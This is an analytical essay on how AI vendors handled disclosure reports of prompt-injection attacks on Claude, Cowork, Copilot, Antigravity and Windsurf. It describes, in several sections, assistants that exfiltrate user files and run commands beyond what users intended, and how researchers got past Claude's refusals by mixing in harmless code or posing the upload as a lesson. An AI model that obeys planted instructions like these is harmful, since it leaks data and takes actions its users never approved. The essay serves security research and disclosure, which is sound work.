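By OpenAI's own later usage, a problem can lack a final fix and still be a security problem. Its January 2026 post on leaks through web addresses, filed under both "Safety" and "Security", calls them "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix". In 2024, labeling planted memories a safety issue was enough to close the report. The label no longer has to end a report, because OpenAI now also pays for some safety reports, but a researcher would still have to show harm and an attack that works at least half the time. Rehberger's web page, which succeeded two or three times, might not have met that standard.

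## The argument that the risk was documented: Claude's file uploads

Anthropic closed a report from Johann Rehberger about Claude as a model safety issue, the same label OpenAI had applied to planted memories seventeen months earlier. Five days later, when his account of the leak was already public, Anthropic told him that the report was in scope and should not have been closed.

Anthropic had a better defense than the label. Claude's documentation had warned customers that a stranger's text could trick Claude into sending their data away, and had asked them to watch for this. Anthropic had also restricted the addresses that Claude's programs could contact. Someone who accepts that planted text will sometimes trick Claude can still dispute whether the warning made customers responsible for the loss, and whether the restriction worked as Anthropic had led them to expect.

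### How a document could upload a conversation

Claude can write and run programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. In 2025 Anthropic began to let those programs use the network. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that this access was on by default on certain plans. The default setting was "Package managers only", meaning services such as npm and PyPI that supply ready-made code. Anthropic said the setting "balances functionality with security".

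The setting relied on an allow-list. Its first entry was Anthropic's own API, the interface other people's programs use to access Claude. Anyone can open an API account, and each request carries a key that identifies the account. A program in one customer's sandbox could therefore contact Anthropic's server with a different customer's key.

In Rehberger's demonstration on Embrace The Red, a user asks Claude to summarize a document from the attacker. The document contains instructions for Claude to look up the user's last conversation, using a feature that searches past chats, and save it as a file in the sandbox. Claude then runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic's Files API, a storage service for documents, using the attacker's API key. The file appears in the attacker's account, where the attacker can open it in a chat.

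Rehberger put the limit at 30 MB per upload, and the planted text could include instructions for several uploads. 30 MB of plain text is roughly five million words, so years of conversations would fit in one file.

Getting Claude to cooperate was harder. The attack worked on the first try, but then Claude refused for a long time, objecting in particular to an API key in plain text. Disguising the key with simple encodings didn't work reliably, but mixing in harmless code, such as a command to print a greeting, did. Rehberger did not publish the exact text.

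### Closed within an hour

Rehberger reported the leak through HackerOne on October 25, 2025. An hour later he received a reply calling it a model safety issue that was "explicitly out of scope" under Anthropic's policy. He published his account, then updated it on October 30 to say that Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration vulnerabilities like this one were in scope. He attributed the closure to a "process hiccup" that the company would work on.

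Anthropic reversed itself more clearly than any other vendor discussed so far. It conceded that its decision was wrong, and Rehberger mentions no new evidence in his account that could explain the change. Slack patched its product without withdrawing its argument, and OpenAI fixed a leak but let its decision on planted memories stand.

A triage error is a plausible explanation. A reviewer can compare a report with a list of exclusions in an hour, but would hardly have time to reproduce an attack that its discoverer had struggled to repeat. A hurried reviewer could easily have treated planted text as covered by Anthropic's exclusion for model prompts and responses. Rehberger doesn't say whether HackerOne's staff or Anthropic's wrote the reply. The word "explicitly" was wrong in either case, since the rules didn't mention injection.

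Anthropic's later conduct also supports this explanation. The security firm Oasis Security reported the same upload route through Anthropic's disclosure program, and *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes Anthropic as responsive and working on the problem.

However, an error explains why Anthropic closed the report but not why it looked at the report again. The most obvious reason is Rehberger's post. His blog has many readers in the security industry, and a researcher without such an audience might never have received a correction. The exclusion also stayed in Anthropic's rules until May 2026, so another reviewer could have made the same mistake.

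### The same route in Cowork

Anthropic had changed the report's label but had not announced any change to the product. SecurityWeek asked whether the company planned a mitigation and had not received an answer when it published its article.

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on files on the user's own computer, as a research preview. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork could upload those files to an attacker through the same API. Rehberger had reported the route 81 days earlier. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the vulnerability but not fixed it.

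In the demonstration, the user connects Cowork to a folder of real estate documents and uploads a Word file disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. The file also contains instructions for Claude to send the largest file it can find to the attacker's account, written in 1-point white text on a white background with almost no space between the lines. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers without asking the user for approval.

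PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku. In a separate test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.5 a malicious guide to building a software integration, and it also uploaded customer records, although PromptArmor considered it more resistant to injection. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests don't show how often either model fails.

Two press reports, *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (Security Boulevard, 2026) and *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026), wrongly traced the flaw to Claude Code. Rehberger had found it in the ordinary chat product, claude.ai. The difference matters for judging the repair, because Anthropic builds the sandboxes for Claude Code, Cowork and claude.ai differently.

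### What the warning could excuse

The reply that closed Rehberger's report cited the policy and the safety label, not the documentation. But Anthropic did warn customers in the documentation that Claude "can be tricked into sending information from its context" to malicious third parties. It listed the kinds of data at risk, including prompts, projects and connected Google services, and recommended that customers monitor Claude while using the feature and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

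On this basis Anthropic could have argued that nobody knows how to make an assistant with network access immune to planted text, that it had said so, and that customers who left the feature on accepted the risk. Those customers could have switched network access off or allowed only domains they chose. The argument has some force, because a vendor can't remove every risk from a useful product, and describing the remaining risk is better than hiding it.

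The argument also assumes that customers could tell how much risk remained. "Package managers only" suggests that the programs can reach package managers and nothing else. The full list of approved domains was public, but to see the risk, a customer had to notice that it included the API and realize that the API would accept a file for anyone's account. According to Luz (2026), in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click*, the sandbox could also reach companies that collect usage data.

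A customer who read the warning could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had responded to the danger of network access by limiting it by default. Rehberger feared that users would make this assumption. Many of them had probably never looked at the setting, because it was the default. A warning is a better excuse when the customer has chosen to remove a restriction, for example by opening the sandbox to the whole internet.

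The advice to watch Claude is even weaker. At 100 megabits per second, a 30 MB upload takes about two and a half seconds, so someone watching would have to recognize the problem and stop Claude in that time. In Cowork, the user could see the full request only by expanding a block labeled "Running command". The request would have shown a file going to Anthropic, whose servers Claude uses anyway, and the only sign of theft would have been a key that belonged to someone else.

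Cowork was also meant for people who don't program. Anthropic promoted it partly as a way to have tasks done in parallel with other work, according to Security Boulevard. An Anthropic support page told users to monitor it for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, and advised against giving it access to sensitive local files. PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organize their desktops, and quoted Simon Willison's view that it was unfair to expect ordinary users to spot suspicious actions.

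In May 2026, Anthropic made much the same case against relying on users. *How we contain Claude across products* reported that people using Claude Code had approved about 93% of permission requests, and that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. It said that an office worker without technical training shouldn't be expected to judge a command. A table comparing Anthropic's products listed reliance on the user as not applicable to claude.ai and Cowork, though claude.ai's documentation had told customers in October 2025 to watch for unexpected behavior.

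The same article describes the upload route under the heading "Risk we missed". That is hard to reconcile with the defense that Anthropic had documented the risk. If Anthropic had not realized that data could leave through an approved domain, it could not have warned customers that this might happen. A general warning can cover dangers its author didn't foresee, but customers can't use it to judge whether a setting that appears to prevent a danger actually does. By the time Cowork launched, Anthropic could no longer say it had missed the risk, because Rehberger had reported it 79 days earlier.

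### Addresses and accounts

Anthropic could also argue that its allow-list did what it was meant to do. The list restricted which servers a program could contact, and the program contacted only a server on the list. Anthropic comes close to making this argument in its article: "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

The table compares a legitimate request to Anthropic's API with the one in the attack. The last row refers to the check that Anthropic later added to Cowork.

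| | Legitimate request | Attacker's request |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Credential | The session's own token | The attacker's API key |
| Account it reaches | The user's | The attacker's |
| Decision based on the allow-list | Allow | Allow |
| Decision in Cowork after the fix | Allow | Block |

Microsoft's rule for Windows, which counts only breaches of a named boundary, would favor Anthropic, because Anthropic had promised a limit on addresses and had said nothing about accounts. But customers care little about addresses for their own sake. Willison (2026) says Cowork's list is meant to help protect users against injections that steal their data, and the list failed to do that.

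This case also involves a more traditional boundary, the one between customers. Anthropic says that its security work on claude.ai was about protecting its own infrastructure and "each tenant from one another", where a tenant is a customer who shares that infrastructure. In Rehberger's attack, one customer obtained another's conversation. Anthropic was probably thinking of a customer who breaks out of a sandbox, whereas here Claude sent the data. But the result is the same for the person whose data was taken, and the service that accepted the file was Anthropic's own.

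Anthropic now says an allow-list is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there, so when Anthropic allowed its own API, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Unlike Salesforce, whose approved domain had expired, Anthropic never lost control of the address it had approved.

The weakness is closer to the one Rehberger found in OpenAI's check on links, which approved Microsoft's rentable storage. In both cases the domain's owner was trustworthy, but the attacker was one of its customers. An attacker could also use the package managers this way, since npm, PyPI and GitHub all let account holders publish material. Rehberger thought it quite possible that other domains on Claude's list would allow similar attacks, but he did not demonstrate one.

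He proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Legitimate programs could still use the API, so users would lose little. Like the confirmation he had recommended for ChatGPT's memory, this restriction would not require changing the model.

Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's text and seemed to treat the key as suspicious, which casts doubt on Anthropic's argument that the model could not have helped because there was "nothing anomalous for it to catch". The refusals delayed him but did not prevent the attack, and once he found a wording that worked, the allow-list did not block him.

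### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic first responded publicly to PromptArmor with a plan, which Apostol reported on January 16. The company would update Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which its programs run, and change how it interacts with the API. By May, Anthropic said it had fixed the problem but did not say when. It credited a "third-party disclosure" without naming PromptArmor, but the details match PromptArmor's report, and Willison (2026) recognized the route as one he had covered before.

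The fix places a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if it carries the token that the machine received for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or another program. Rehberger had proposed essentially this fix in October.

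In July 2026 the security company Armadin described a way to remove the network restrictions from Cowork on Windows by replacing the allow-list with a wildcard, an entry that matches every address. Anthropic did not consider it a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the victim's computer, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). That is a better reason than the one Rehberger received, because someone who can run programs as the user can usually read the user's files without Cowork, while an attacker who relies on a malicious document has no such access.

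It is less clear whether Anthropic also closed the route in claude.ai, where Rehberger first found it. The route was still open when Oasis Security tested it in a default claude.ai session with no connected tools. Oasis published its findings on March 18, 2026, 144 days after Rehberger's report.

The attack began with a link that opened a new chat with a question already in the text box. HTML tags in the link contained further instructions that the user couldn't see before pressing Enter. Claude searched the user's earlier conversations for one about health, saved it as a file and uploaded it with the attacker's key. Oasis also found that addresses on claude.com could forward visitors to any website, so an attacker could deliver the link by buying a Google ad that displayed Anthropic's domain.

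Luz first tried to have Claude send the stolen text to the attacker's account as an ordinary prompt. This failed because account holders can't read back the prompts sent with their keys. The Files API solved the problem, although an attacker couldn't download an uploaded file directly and had to ask Claude to read it out. Luz gives the limit as 500 MB per file, compared with Rehberger's 30 MB, and doesn't explain the difference.

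Claude was easier to persuade this time. The hidden text presented the upload as a programming lesson and described the key as a dummy that Anthropic would reject. Luz says this worked consistently.

Anthropic fixed the flaw that let a link carry hidden instructions. According to Luz, it was still addressing the remaining issues, the upload route and the forwarding addresses. The link fix blocked Oasis's way of delivering instructions, but Rehberger's attack did not depend on the link because it delivered them in a document.

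Oasis revised its page on May 27, but the page still describes those issues as "currently being addressed", though that wording may be out of date. Anthropic's article from the same month describes the proxy only for Cowork, as does InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) in July. Anthropic may have made a similar change to claude.ai without announcing it. It runs that sandbox on its own servers, so it would not have to install anything on customers' computers. But neither company's account confirms a repair in the product Rehberger reported.

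## The argument that the user approved it or trusted the source

Anthropic had warned every Claude user about the same general risk. When an assistant runs on the user's own computer, its vendor can often point to a specific action the user took, such as opening the folder, installing the extension or accepting the command, and add that the assistant did only what the user had permission to do. This argument suits coding tools well, because programmers run other people's code every day.

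Microsoft used this argument in October 2025 when it rejected a report from Tenable about Copilot Chat, the extension that adds GitHub's coding assistant to Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code).

### An instruction in a file name

When someone sends Copilot Chat a message, the extension adds the names of the files in the open folder to the prompt. Anyone who can name a file in that folder can therefore get text to the model. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how an attacker could use this to steal data:

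1. The attacker adds a text file to a code repository. The file's name is a sentence telling any AI assistant to open the file and follow the instructions inside.
2. The text in the file claims that the project needs setting up and tells Copilot to run a program called setup.py, which the attacker has put in the same folder.
3. The victim copies the repository, opens the folder in VS Code and sends Copilot any message, even "hello".
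4. Copilot runs setup.py, which reads a file on the victim's computer and sends it to the attacker's website.

Tenable's program stole only a file that records the version of macOS, but it could have read anything the victim could read. The test used agent mode, in which Copilot can run commands itself.

Tenable acknowledged that the attack didn't work every time and that some of the actions needed the user's approval, but argued that people may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup.py is an ordinary step in many projects. It also tested a version without setup.py, in which Copilot sent the data by visiting a web address. That version requires the attacker to plant fewer files but the victim to approve more actions.

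Tenable wrote to GitHub on July 9, 2025, but GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On August 6 Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that the project's instructions directed security reports to Microsoft, so it reported the problem there. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video that day and again on August 12. Tenable saw neither message until September 4 and sent a video on September 10.

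On October 3 Microsoft replied that the behavior was not a security vulnerability because it matched the intended design of VS Code's Workspace Trust feature. The attack still worked when Tenable repeated it on October 20, the day it sent Microsoft a draft of its advisory. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the information with its engineers. The advisory records nothing after that and states that there will be no fix.

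### What trust in a folder covers

The first time someone opens a folder, VS Code shows a dialog where they choose whether to trust whoever wrote the files in it. People who decline can still work on the code in a restricted mode, but Copilot Chat stays off, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

The Workspace Trust dialog protects users even when no AI assistant is involved. A project can include a file named tasks.json, which lists commands for VS Code to run, and a stranger's file could list harmful ones. This gives Microsoft a strong defense, because an attacker whose files are in a folder the victim trusts could use tasks.json to run commands without Copilot.

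In its reply, Microsoft discussed a user who manually adds a malicious file. Tenable's victim does less, because the attacker can put the file in the repository before the victim copies it. But the victim also has to declare trust in the repository's authors, which is the decision the dialog asks for. The attack Tenable demonstrated gave a hostile author little that the victim hadn't already granted, so Microsoft had a reasonable basis for refusing the report.

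The defense is weaker when a file arrives after the user has already trusted the folder. Suppose a programmer trusts the folder of a project she maintains, then loads a stranger's proposed change into it for review. VS Code already treats the folder as trusted, so it shows no dialog, and the stranger's file names go into Copilot's next prompt even though she has never said that she trusts the stranger.

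The security company ARMO has compared the approvals that developer tools require before they run code from a project's files:

| What runs the code | Approval required | ARMO's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which loads a project's command-line settings | The user approves the exact contents, and again after any edit | Strong |
| VS Code's tasks.json | Once per folder | Medium |
| Local MCP servers in Claude Desktop and Cursor | Once per server, plus a restart | Medium |
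| Install scripts in npm packages | None, unless the user has chosen to block them | Weak |
| Startup commands in development container settings | None | None |

Requiring approval again after every edit, as direnv does, would be too disruptive in a folder that its owner edits all day. VS Code could require it only when the user loads someone else's changes.

Hidden instructions seem to make the trust decision even less informed. Johann Rehberger reported in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible Unicode characters, so someone who carefully read every file would still miss them. However, few people read every file in a project, and a malicious build script can be hard to spot too, which is why the dialog is about whether the user trusts the authors. The bigger change is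 that trusting a folder now covers more than it used to. Before assistants, neither a text file in a trusted folder nor its name did anything by itself.

### GitHub's rule on accepted changes

GitHub's bounty rules did not decide Tenable's case, because they exclude Copilot Chat in VS Code and direct those reports to Microsoft. But in them GitHub makes the consent argument more precisely than Microsoft did in its reply. GitHub writes, "Copilot proposes; you decide", and holds that if a user accepts a change to a project, including its scripts and configuration, or runs the result, the outcome follows from the user's decision. To be eligible, a report must show Copilot applying or executing the change "without the confirmation that step normally requires".

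This rule is easy to apply, because a triager can watch a recording and see whether the confirmation appeared. If Tenable's victim had approved the command that ran setup.py, GitHub would have rejected a similar report. The rule applies whether or not the user could have understood the request. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" shows the program's name but not what it does, and Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of such requests suggests that few people would check.

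A flaw in Copilot version 1.372.0 comes closer to meeting GitHub's condition. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, Copilot's tool for fetching web pages could also open files outside the project folder without the user's approval. VS Code normally requires users to confirm any access to files outside the folder, The Stack reports, so this was a missing confirmation in GitHub's sense. INCIBE rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026) records that MITRE assigned the CVE number, so the entry is not evidence that Microsoft accepted the report.

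GitHub's wording has a gap, though, because a vendor that asks its users for fewer confirmations could have fewer eligible reports. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes the same file name attack on Windsurf, another coding tool based on VS Code. Windsurf let its assistant open web pages without asking. The planted text told the assistant to open an address and include the user's name, the project's contents and other details in it. The user only had to ask for help getting started. A triager could say that no confirmation was missing, because Windsurf never required one for that step.

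Windsurf said that Workspace Trust partly mitigated the problem, but it put the bug in its queue and told Tenable in September that it was still thinking through a solution. Tenable suggested requiring approval before the assistant opens a page. When Tenable published its advisory on October 14, three months after first reporting the problem, Windsurf had not released a fix.

### Antigravity, where refusing trust disables the product

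Declining trust in Windsurf turns off the AI chat, which Tenable said "effectively prevents AI coding assistant from functioning as an AI coding assistant". Google inherited this design when it licensed Windsurf's code, for about $2.4 billion according to Rehberger, and it released Antigravity on November 18, 2025. Antigravity's page-opening tool still worked without approval, although Rehberger had reported this to Windsurf in May.

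In Antigravity, someone who declines trust sees a chat window that never finishes loading. *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, argues that trust there is just a requirement for using the product, not a deliberate grant of privileges. Google's dialog does warn that an agent may take "unsafe actions based on the files' content", which can lead to stolen or lost data, and users could open a doubtful project in a different editor. But if everyone who wants to use Antigravity on a project has to click the same button, the click shows little about how far they trust the project's authors.

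In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published that November, a user asks Gemini to add an Oracle payment feature to a program and gives it a link to a guide found online. Halfway through, the guide contains instructions in 1-point type for Gemini to collect passwords and code from the project and send them out using Antigravity's browser. The attack does not depend on who wrote the files in the folder.

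Two of Antigravity's protections should have stopped this. By default, Gemini is not allowed to read files that the project's owner has told the version control system to ignore, where programmers often keep passwords. But Gemini printed one such file with a terminal command. The browser had an allow-list, but Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. The attack needed the browser feature to be on, though PromptArmor said it had found three other leaks that didn't need it.

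PromptArmor did not report the leaks because Google had already indicated that it knew about such risks, so Google made no decision on this case. Google's warning to new users about data theft and its page of known issues show its position. Deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) reports that around the same time, Google called the behavior in another researcher's injection report expected, already known and out of scope.

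PromptArmor objects to the warning because Google designed Antigravity for people who aren't watching its agents. One of its main features lets users run several agents at once and check on them when convenient, and under the recommended settings the agent decides when to ask for approval. A second objection is that the user chose the web guide only as a source of information about Oracle's software, and that choice doesn't authorize the guide's author to collect the user's passwords.

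### When the user has said no

Mindgard reported a different attack to Google on November 19, the day after Antigravity's release. A malicious project contains a file of rules for the assistant. When the user sends any message, the rules make the assistant copy a configuration file from the project into Antigravity's own settings folder. Antigravity then runs a command in that file every time it starts, whichever project is open. Uninstalling and reinstalling Antigravity doesn't remove the command.

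On November 21 Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and referred Mindgard to the known issues page. Mindgard objected the same day, and Google reopened the report. On November 25 Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the page's description of data theft, and published its account. Later that day Google told Mindgard that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether to fix the flaw. Google initially thought the flaw wasn't severe enough for a reward. Publicity can't explain the reopening, which came before Mindgard published, but it may have sped up the bug filing.

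Mindgard argued that the attack wasn't prompt injection, because Antigravity's designers meant the assistant to obey a project's rules. That argument was risky, since Google could have agreed and called the result intended behavior. Mindgard's better argument was that the attack worked even with automatic terminal commands switched off and the assistant's access to files outside the project disabled. A user with those settings had refused the kind of action the attacker got the assistant to perform. Google also asks researchers, in its list of known issues, to report attacks that run commands when automatic execution is off.

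Google treated a later report about these stricter settings as a vulnerability. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Pillar Security found a way to run code in Antigravity's Secure Mode. Pillar's researcher Dan Lisichkin wrote that an attacker could succeed "under the exact configuration a security-conscious user would rely on to prevent it". Pillar reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28 and paid a bounty. ndevtk's *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026) notes that Antigravity's agent can change the editor's settings in a trusted folder without a prompt, which can lead to running code. It cites the same line from Google's list, because an assistant in Secure Mode shouldn't be able to run code without asking.

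### Calendar events and Claude's extensions

Installing an extension is a clearer act of consent than opening a folder. Extensions for Claude's desktop app are MCP servers that run on the user's computer, and some can run commands there. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February 2026, describes an attack on a user who has connected Claude to Google Calendar and installed an extension that can run commands. The user asks Claude to check the latest calendar events "and then take care of it for me". One event, titled "Task Management", tells Claude to download code from a repository and run its build file. Claude does so without asking.

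LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic, which declined to fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic said the flaw "falls outside our current threat model" because users choose which MCP servers to run and grant them permissions. A spokesperson added that the victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with other third-party software.

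That advice would not have protected the victim in the attack LayerX described. Caution about third-party software helps against a malicious extension, but this extension was not malicious. The malicious text was in the calendar event, so a user could have checked the extension's code and still lost control of the computer.

The permission to run without prompts is a stronger argument. LayerX says that Claude ran the code without the user's awareness or consent, and its report doesn't discuss the permission setting. Both companies may be right, since a user can give a tool permission in advance and still be unaware of a command it later runs. Anthropic could say that anyone who turns off prompts accepts that Claude will act on its own judgment, even when that judgment is poor. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a program that can run code unless the user explicitly consents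 to that transfer. Permission to use the tool doesn't cover this, because the user was thinking of their own requests when they gave it.

LayerX also rated the flaw 10 out of 10, which is hard to justify for an attack that requires the victim to have installed a particular kind of extension, switched off its prompts and made a vague request.

Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX, called for a "shared responsibility" model that would specify who secures each layer of an AI tool. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) found that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the facts, and that people disagreed about whether vendors or their corporate customers should make the settings safe. Anthropic defended its decision a day after LayerX published, and neither company has announced a change since.

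### If running a program were a vulnerability

Anthropic used a similar defense for MCP. In the protocol's local mode, called stdio, an application starts an MCP server by running a command from its configuration. Anyone who can change the configuration can choose the command. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026) calls this a critical flaw in the official software kits for building MCP products. Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and left it to developers to check what goes into the configuration.

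The vendors' strongest argument is in the security policy of the Model Context Protocol project. Its maintainers write that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the kits don't try to protect the application from it. If starting a hostile program counted as a flaw in whatever started it, every operating system and command line would be vulnerable, and no vendor could fix the flaw without removing the ability to run programs. Discussing OX's finding, ARMO similarly points out that many developer tools run commands from configuration files and differ in how strong an approval they require first.

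OX proposed that the kits accept only approved commands or servers described in a manifest. BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes the objection that such limits would make a general standard less flexible. The limits might also fail. One of the ten product flaws that OX lists is a bypass of this kind of allow-list in a product called Upsonic, using the options of a permitted command.

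But the argument about running programs assumes that the user chose the program. OX describes several ways to get a command into the configuration, and the assumption holds for only some of them:

- **A malicious server in a public directory.** OX got a harmless test entry into nine of eleven directories. A user who installs a server from one has chosen to run it, although they may have trusted the directory to check it.
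- **A web application that lets strangers edit its configuration.** Here no user approved anything. The fault lies with the application's developer, as Anthropic says, and OX lists some of these products as patched.
- **Planted text that makes a coding assistant edit the configuration.** The answer depends on the tool. Cursor, one of the vendors OX contacted, replied that users must click to accept such an edit. Windsurf made the edit and ran the command without a click, according to BD TechTalks.

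flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* includes Cursor's reply and similar ones from the makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two tools for building AI applications. Google answered that it knew about the issue in its Gemini command-line tool and planned no fix soon. The author, a security blogger, takes the matching answers as a sign that nobody had thought hard about the threat. The answers could equally match because they are right for the part of the problem that each vendor controls.

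Anthropic changed only its documentation. According to flyingpenguin, the company added advice to use stdio servers "with caution" after OX's first report. The MCP project still accepts reports about stdio if the affected code is also reachable remotely or if an attacker can escape a sandbox.

### The user's rights in someone else's hands

Vendors often add that the agent held only the user's own rights, as GitHub does in its rule for the MCP server. This limit rules out some serious harms, such as access to other customers' data or to an administrator's powers, but it doesn't distinguish vulnerabilities from ordinary behavior. Vendors patch flaws in document readers that let a malicious file run code, even though that code usually has only the user's rights too. On a personal computer, those rights give access to nearly everything an attacker would want to steal.

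In these attacks the assistant is a confused deputy, so it also matters who wrote the instruction and whether the user had agreed to let that person control that kind of action.

| Attack | Who wrote the instruction | What the user had approved | Does the approval cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable, Copilot Chat | An author of the project | Trust in the project's authors | Yes, unless the file arrived later |
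| PromptArmor, Antigravity | The author of a web page | Reading the page | No |
| Mindgard, Antigravity | An author of the project | Trust in the project, with outside access off | Not for files outside the project |
| LayerX, Claude Desktop | Whoever created the calendar event | Running the extension without prompts | Disputed |

On this test, Microsoft had the best case of the four for relying on consent, although its dialog mentions neither file names nor assistants. The dialog would still be a poor reason to reject a report in which the instruction came from outside the folder. Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on Antigravity with a ticket in Linear, a service for tracking software tasks. When the developer asked the assistant to fetch the ticket, hidden instructions in it took over the developer's computer. Even if the developer trusted everyone who wrote the files in the folder,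 someone else could have written the ticket.

Rehberger points to a feature in GitHub Copilot that asks for consent at a better moment. Copilot shows the developer what an MCP tool has returned, and the developer decides whether to add it to the prompt. The developer is then approving a particular text from a particular source rather than a whole folder. This check would still fail against the ticket if Copilot displayed the text the way Antigravity did, because the developer would see an ordinary ticket and approve it.

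## The argument that nobody else was harmed: refused and accepted reports compared

In most of the cases so far, planted text worked against someone other than its author. When a researcher tricks an assistant into breaking its own rules and affects nobody else, the vendor has a simpler defense, because the researcher has taken nothing from anyone. Microsoft used this defense when it closed several reports about Copilot from John Russell, a security engineer, and it has announced no change to those decisions. Over roughly the same period, it accepted and fixed other flaws in Copilot, apparently without a dispute.

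### Russell's reports

BleepingComputer's *Are Copilot prompt injection flaws vulnerabilities or AI limits?* reported the disagreement on January 6, 2026. The IT company TecnetOne counts four issues in Russell's account. He extracted Copilot's system prompt, the standing instructions Microsoft gives the model, through both direct and indirect injection, and ran commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes programs.

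The remaining issue caused the most argument. Copilot blocks uploads of certain file types. Russell converted a blocked file to base64, which encodes any data as ordinary characters ("Hi!" becomes "SGkh"), and uploaded the result as plain text. Copilot could then rebuild the original file inside the session and analyze it.

Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese summary of the BleepingComputer article, relays Microsoft's reply that it had assessed Russell's cases as out of scope under its published criteria. Microsoft's usual reasons for ruling a case out of scope include that nobody crossed a security boundary, that the effect stayed within the finder's own environment, or that the report revealed only low-privileged information. Microsoft didn't say which reason applied to which report.

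Other researchers were divided. According to Mynavi News, one agreed with Russell that the file trick was a vulnerability. Others saw only poor input checking, which they still considered a weakness, but they thought it wrong to press a vendor over each instance. TecnetOne reports that one expert recalled a Word document whose invisible instructions made Copilot behave erratically and crash. It also reports the opposing view that all of this happens because language models cannot separate instructions from data.

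Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. That is a good reply to the claim that the behavior is unavoidable, but it doesn't address Microsoft's reasons, because a competitor's refusal has no bearing on who was harmed. A model that refuses in one test may also comply in a later one. Johann Rehberger eventually got Claude to upload a conversation after it had declined many times.

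### Why Microsoft sees no boundary

A boundary has to separate two parties, and when a user attacks only their own session, the other party is the vendor. Each of Russell's reports looks different from the vendor's side.

The system prompt belongs to Microsoft. If disclosing it could hurt only Microsoft, then Microsoft can decide that it isn't a secret, just as it excludes leaked server names from its bounty program. It couldn't decide that about a customer's mail. Indirect injection changes little, because if a stranger's document makes Copilot print its system prompt, the text appears to the person who opened the document, and the stranger still needs an exfiltration channel to see it.

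The file check is harder to judge because the answer depends on whom the check protects. A user who gets Copilot to read a forbidden type of file gains a feature and loses nothing. But if an employer relied on the check to keep certain files out of Copilot, an employee who encoded one would be getting around the employer's rule, and the employer would be a second party with a reason to complain. Russell's case, as reported, involved only Copilot's own restriction.

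Running commands in the sandbox is the easiest of the three to defend. Microsoft built the sandbox so that Copilot could run programs safely, and a command that stays inside it does what the sandbox permits.

The evidence for this argument is weak because researchers who follow the rules test only on their own accounts, so a flaw that could hurt other people may at first seem to affect only the researcher. Trying the attack on a second test account usually shows whether other people are at risk, and could have done so in the Slack AI dispute. Vendors can reasonably ask for that test, but a report without it doesn't show that the flaw is harmless to others.

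The argument also doesn't cover the Word document that crashed Copilot, because the person who lost the use of the assistant wasn't the one who wrote the instructions. To refuse that report, Microsoft would have to rely on its separate rule for attackers who only influence what a model writes.

### What an assistant gives away about itself

One reply to Microsoft is that a system prompt may contain secrets. According to TecnetOne, OWASP, which publishes a list of top AI risks, does not regard disclosure as a vulnerability in itself. The danger arises if the prompt contains sensitive data, if the developer uses it to enforce security rules, or if reading it helps someone get around controls or gain privileges. OWASP adds that attackers can infer much of a prompt from the assistant's responses.

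A leaked prompt that contains a password is serious, but the mistake was putting the password in the prompt. Neither TecnetOne nor Mynavi News mentions any secret in the prompt Russell extracted.

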